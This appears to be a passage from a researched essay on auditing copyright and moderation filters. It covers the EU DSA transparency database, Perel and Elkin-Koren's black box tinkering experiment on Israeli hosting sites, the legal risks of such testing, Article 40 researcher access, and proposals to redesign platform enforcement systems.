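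The database has a similar problem with labels. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (Ranucci, Leijten and Graus, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 99.8% of statements rely on the platform's own terms instead of a law. Infringing copyright normally violates those terms too, so a platform can truthfully file the same removal under "intellectual property" or under a catch-all category for other violations. Any count of copyright decisions therefore depends partly on how each platform labels its removals.

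In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined 1.58 billion statements that eight social media platforms submitted to a database between March and October 2024. Every platform completed the required fields, but they used one vague category for about 41% of decisions on average, almost the same share as when the database began. Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and TikTok never filled in the optional fields. TikTok also submitted more than 12,000 statements on a single day that dated the removal before the post. These were about 0.1% of its statements that day, but a simple automatic check would have caught them.

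Contradictions about automation are more serious for the article's argument, because the database can't establish how much enforcement is algorithmic if platforms can't report consistently whether software made a decision. X reported that people made 99% of its decisions and made them without delay, which Tessa and colleagues find implausible. Facebook and Instagram described extensive fully automated moderation in their own reports but declared none in the database, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025).

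The database also omits the moderated content to protect privacy. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) defends this as a reasonable choice for a system meant to provide transparency at scale. A statement about the film review would identify YouTube, the type of restriction and whether software made the decision, but readers could not watch the 12 seconds to judge whether the critic had a right to use them.

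Platforms must also publish summary reports that include the error rates of their automated systems. The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* says the first reports in a common format appeared in February 2026. The reports use the same categories as the database, and Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* says officials expect this to make contradictions easier to find. The error rates could be valuable, but a platform that counts only successful complaints as errors will understate them.

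Unlike voluntary reporting, these duties come with penalties. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly because its public archive of advertisements lacked required information, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act*. The case shows that the Commission will punish inadequate disclosure, although it did not concern copyright or the decision database.

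### Why the authors turned to testing

In *Black Box Tinkering*, Perel and Elkin-Koren concluded that proper accountability was "impossible" through passively reading what platforms publish. That now looks too strong. Since 2017, YouTube has begun reporting how many claims it handles and how often uploaders win disputes, and the EU has created a database that gave researchers enough information to catch platforms contradicting themselves.

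Still, these disclosures rarely let anyone outside the platform judge whether a particular removal was right. Elkin-Koren and Perel's alternative was to upload their own material and record what happened, much as the judge in *Viacom* had suggested that rights holders could learn about Video ID by using it. Testers who make a clip know what is in it and who owns it, so they can compare the platform's decision with the correct one.

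## Testing the systems from outside

Black box tinkering means testing a system from outside by giving it chosen inputs and recording what it does. In their 2017 essay on the method, Perel and Elkin-Koren draw on the computer scientist Edward Felten, who defends people's freedom to tinker with technology they own. But people who test YouTube don't own it, and most of the legal problems with the method arise because the software runs on Google's computers under Google's terms.

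The film critic could test Content ID without seeing any code. The critic would upload the 12-second clip with spoken criticism, then the same 12 seconds without it. If Content ID blocked both, the criticism made no difference. The critic could then try 6 seconds and 24 seconds, and if Content ID blocked only the longer clip, try 15 to narrow down the threshold. The critic would also upload a clip of their own footage as a control. If Content ID blocked that too, the cause probably wasn't copyright. The critic would have to work quickly, because the studio could change its instructions between uploads.

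Neither the source code nor YouTube's published totals would show what happens to this particular review, but the test does.

### From legal obstacle to remedy

*Challenging The Black Box* mentions tinkering only in a list of barriers to public scrutiny, as something the law obstructs. By 2017, Perel and Elkin-Koren had made tinkering their main remedy.

Elkin-Koren and Perel supported outside testing because the other checks depend on what platforms report or on uploaders who take the trouble to appeal. Testers don't need the platform's cooperation or an uploader who has already been harmed. For example, they can check how a site treats parody before it removes a real user's parody.

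The essay's model is a study of Chinese censorship by the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts. They opened accounts on 100 social media sites, posted texts on different subjects and recorded which ones disappeared. They found that censors tolerated a lot of criticism of the government but removed posts about protests and other collective action, a rule that no Chinese website would have published.

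### The Israeli experiment

Perel and Elkin-Koren tried the method on Israeli hosting sites in 2013, when courts handled only a small part of copyright enforcement in Israel. Elkin-Koren counted 687 copyright lawsuits from 2010 to 2013 and, over a shorter period, 7,091 requests to Google to remove Israeli pages from its search results. Defendants raised fair use in only 11% of the court cases she examined.

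The researchers chose sites that Israeli web forums named as the most popular for sharing files, and checked their choice with a large advertising company. They prepared three kinds of image and six kinds of video, many of them differing from another in one respect. According to Copyright Evidence, for example, one clip combined lawful footage with copyrighted music and another contained only the footage. Some lawful images carried a © mark and others didn't, so the researchers could see whether the mark alone affected a site's response. They also made a home video of a toddler singing 48 seconds of a copyrighted song, which they considered a clear case of fair use.

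The test had four stages:

1. The researchers uploaded each file. If the upload failed, they assumed that the site had filtered it.
2. If the file was still online after 72 hours, they sent the site a notice claiming that it probably infringed copyright.
3. If the site removed the file, they recorded whether it told the uploader, gave a reason, identified the complainant and offered a way to object.
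4. Two weeks later they tried to upload the file again, to see whether the site had learned to block it.

| Result | Video sites | Image sites |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered material at upload | 25% | about 10% |
| Removed infringing material after a notice | 50% | 12.5% |
| Removed lawful material after a notice | 25% (the toddler video) | one-third |
| Told the uploader about a removal | 100% | 11% |

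Elkin-Koren concluded that the sites were inconsistent and therefore unpredictable. Some filtered material that others accepted, some removed plainly lawful files because a stranger complained, and others ignored complaints about real infringements.

Her account gives percentages but not the number of sites, and the percentages suggest that there were very few. For instance, 12.5% is one site in eight and 11% is about one in nine. If the 25% of video sites was one site in four, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from less than 1% to about 81%. (The interval is only a rough guide, because the researchers picked popular sites and did not draw a random sample.)

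Small numbers may also explain the strangest result, that more image sites removed lawful pictures than infringing ones, since the difference could be only two or three sites. The two figures may not cover the same sites, because a site that filtered the infringing image at upload never received a notice about it. A failed upload could also have been an ordinary technical fault, so the filtering figures may be too high.

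Although it covered only a few sites, the experiment is good evidence that some popular sites removed lawful material on request and that the same file could stay up on one site and be removed from another. It can't establish how common either problem was outside Israel or is now. Israeli law also had no statutory notice-and-takedown or counter-notice procedure. Courts could hold a site liable if it knew about an infringement and left it up, so Israeli sites had much the same reason to remove material as American ones, but no statutory duty to tell the uploader.

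The share of removals that are wrongful depends on what people actually report, so even a much larger test wouldn't measure it. Suppose a site removes infringing videos half the time after a notice and lawful ones a quarter of the time, roughly the Israeli pattern. If 900 of 1,000 notices concern infringing videos, the site removes 450 of those and 25 lawful ones, so about 5% of its removals are wrongful. If only 500 of the notices concern infringing videos, it removes 250 of those and 125 lawful ones, so a third of its removals are wrongful.

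Studies of real notices can supply the missing proportion. According to Copyright Evidence's *Bar-Ziv and Elkin-Koren (2018)*, about 5% of the takedown requests in that study probably targeted lawful material. But these requests went to Google Search and mostly concerned software, so the figure can't simply be combined with results from Israeli video sites.

### The legal risks of testing

Perel and Elkin-Koren devoted part of their essay to the laws that testers might break. The risk of criminal prosecution in the US has fallen since the essay was published, but platforms can still sue testers or close their accounts.

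Section 1201 of the DMCA prohibits people from bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Uploading a clip to see whether it appears doesn't bypass anything, so a simple test is probably safe. The rule could apply if testers break the copy protection on a disc to obtain the clip, or get around access controls to study the filter's code. The Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. In 2024, the Librarian renewed one for good-faith security research but rejected a proposed exemption for testing AI systems for bias and similar problems. The Copyright Office reasoned that these researchers' difficulties came mainly from the platforms' control over their services rather than from section 1201. The current exemptions run until October 2027.

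**Computer intrusion.** The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization. In 2017 testers had reason to fear that breaking a website's terms might count as unauthorized access. A federal court in Washington ruled in 2020 that researchers who planned to create fake profiles on hiring sites, to test for discrimination, would not violate the Act by breaking the sites' terms. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act the next year in *Van Buren v. United States*, holding that people entitled to use part of a computer system do not commit this crime by using that part for an improper purpose. Since 2022 the Justice Department has also had a policy of not charging good-faith security research. A later administration could withdraw the policy, and some state laws are broader than the Act.

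Terms of service are now the most serious barrier to an ordinary test. Breaking a platform's terms may not be a crime, but it can be a breach of contract. The data company hiQ persuaded an appeals court that collecting public LinkedIn profiles was probably not computer intrusion, then lost on the contract claim and accepted a $500,000 judgment. Platforms can also disable accounts without suing, as Facebook did in 2021 to New York University researchers who were studying its political advertisements with data from volunteers. YouTube's terms forbid groundless complaints and disputes, so a tester who copied the second stage of the Israeli experiment would break them and could lose their account.

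Consumer Reports' *New Paper* introduces a study of the legal barriers to auditing algorithms in the public interest and points to the lack of US regulation on testing and transparency standards.

A test that uses infringing material may itself infringe copyright. Testers can argue that their copying is fair use, but getting the owner's permission is safer. Permission wouldn't necessarily spoil the test, because a filter that compares fingerprints can't detect it.

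False notices are harder to justify. A tester without the copyright owner's authority would have to swear falsely that they had it, and section 512(f) lets an injured uploader or platform sue anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material infringes. The notice stage would therefore be the riskiest part of the experiment to repeat in the US.

Tinkering also involves deceiving the people who handle complaints. The Israeli researchers obtained approval from a university ethics committee and told the sites about the experiment afterwards. These precautions are sensible, but they make tinkering look less like something for the general public, as the essay hoped it would be, since a film critic, for example, has no ethics committee and may depend on the channel for a living.

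### What Article 40 gives researchers

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to get data without deceiving anyone. Leerssen's *Outside the Black Box* (2024) describes the Act as moving "from algorithmic transparency to platform observability", so that outsiders can watch what a platform does as well as read explanations of its software.

Article 40 provides two kinds of access, both limited to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under one, qualified researchers, including those at non-profit groups, can ask a platform directly for data that is already public on its site. This could help them track which videos in a sample disappear, but the data would not include videos that Content ID blocked at upload, because those were never public.

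Vetted researchers can also request internal data, which became practical in October 2025 when the detailed rules took effect. The researchers must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. They apply to a national regulator, and if it approves the project, it makes a formal request to the platform. For YouTube, the Irish regulator makes that request.

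A study of whether Content ID blocks lawful film criticism should have a good chance of qualifying. The research must concern "systemic risks" in the EU, which under the Act include harm to freedom of expression. The researchers could ask for a random sample of blocked videos with the matching reference files, which would give a much better estimate of the error rate than a test would. But YouTube could ask the regulator to change the request if sharing the data would expose trade secrets or create a security problem, and the studios might object to sharing their films.

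The Commission has enforced the rules on public data. It fined X partly for obstructing researchers, since X's terms barred even eligible researchers from collecting public data independently. Earlier, in October 2025, it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok made access too burdensome. The Commission did not decide in any of these cases whether a platform must hand over material that its filter blocked.

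Article 40 doesn't replace tinkering, because it depends on a regulator's approval and on the platform supplying complete data. Researchers could use a few test uploads to check whether the data is complete. If YouTube blocked a researcher's clip, for example, the clip should appear in the records YouTube supplies. Article 40 also excludes small services, like many that a national experiment might cover, and it does not expressly give researchers a right to make test uploads.

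### From testing platforms to redesigning them

Testing can reveal that a filter ignores fair use, but it doesn't make the platform change the filter. In their later work, Perel and Elkin-Koren focus more on how to build the systems differently.

In *Separation of Functions for AI*, Elkin-Koren and Perel (2020) argue that platforms use the same software and data to make money and to enforce the law, so commercial goals influence what they remove. Elkin-Koren and Perel propose keeping YouTube's Content ID as a tool for rights holders who want to monetise videos, but requiring YouTube to install an independent system that applies copyright law, including fair use. This system would learn from court decisions and the judgments of people at institutions such as libraries and universities. It would check each Content ID match and prevent YouTube from removing any video the system classified as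 lawful.

The main difficulty is that YouTube has little reason to agree. If the independent system classified the film review as fair use, the studio would lose its claim to the advertising money, and YouTube might lose its share. Elkin-Koren and Perel accept that the proposal would work only if the law required it.

Elkin-Koren and Perel, in *Speech Contestation by Design* (2023), develop a related idea that Elkin-Koren proposed in 2020. Before a platform removed material, a second system, separate from the platform's own, would assess it by a declared set of public values, based on norms from courts or civil society groups. If both systems marked the material for removal, the platform would remove it. If their results differed, the material would stay up until a person or an agreed scoring method settled the matter, and both systems would learn from the outcome. The 2020 proposal covers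 only removals that enforce the law, while the 2023 version could apply to every removal, including those under a platform's own rules.

For copyright, people might be able to review all the disagreements. Rights holders monetise most Content ID claims, so fewer than 250 million of those made in 2025 could have led to a block. If the two systems disagreed about 1% of these, people would have up to 2.5 million cases to review. At ten minutes each, that would take about 200 full-time reviewers a year.

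The harder problem is deciding whose values the second system should apply. Film studios and film critics would both want to influence that choice, and a government that made it could end up controlling speech. Elkin-Koren and Perel reply that their proposal requires a procedure, not a particular balance between competing values. That may help the proposal survive a First Amendment challenge, but somebody must still choose the organizations that supply the norms. A rule that keeps disputed material online also isn't neutral from a rights holder's point of view.

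Elkin-Koren has since supported a broader plan to strengthen government enforcement. In *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy*, Cohen, Edwards and colleagues (2026) propose letting US agencies order technology companies to redesign harmful products. All but the smallest companies would have to keep "diff maps", records of how their engineers turned written policies into code. A diff map for Content ID might show how engineers handled a policy of respecting fair use when they wrote the matching software.

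Elkin-Koren co-signed the paper by Cohen and colleagues but did not write it, and Perel did not sign it. According to its first footnote, the six co-signers support the proposals overall but not necessarily every idea. The paper is not about copyright, and no US agency currently polices whether copyright filters respect fair use, so Congress would have to give an agency that job as well as the new powers. Cohen and colleagues stress that agencies can't make progress without more money, and that the second Trump administration has essentially dismantled one of the most important agencies, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.
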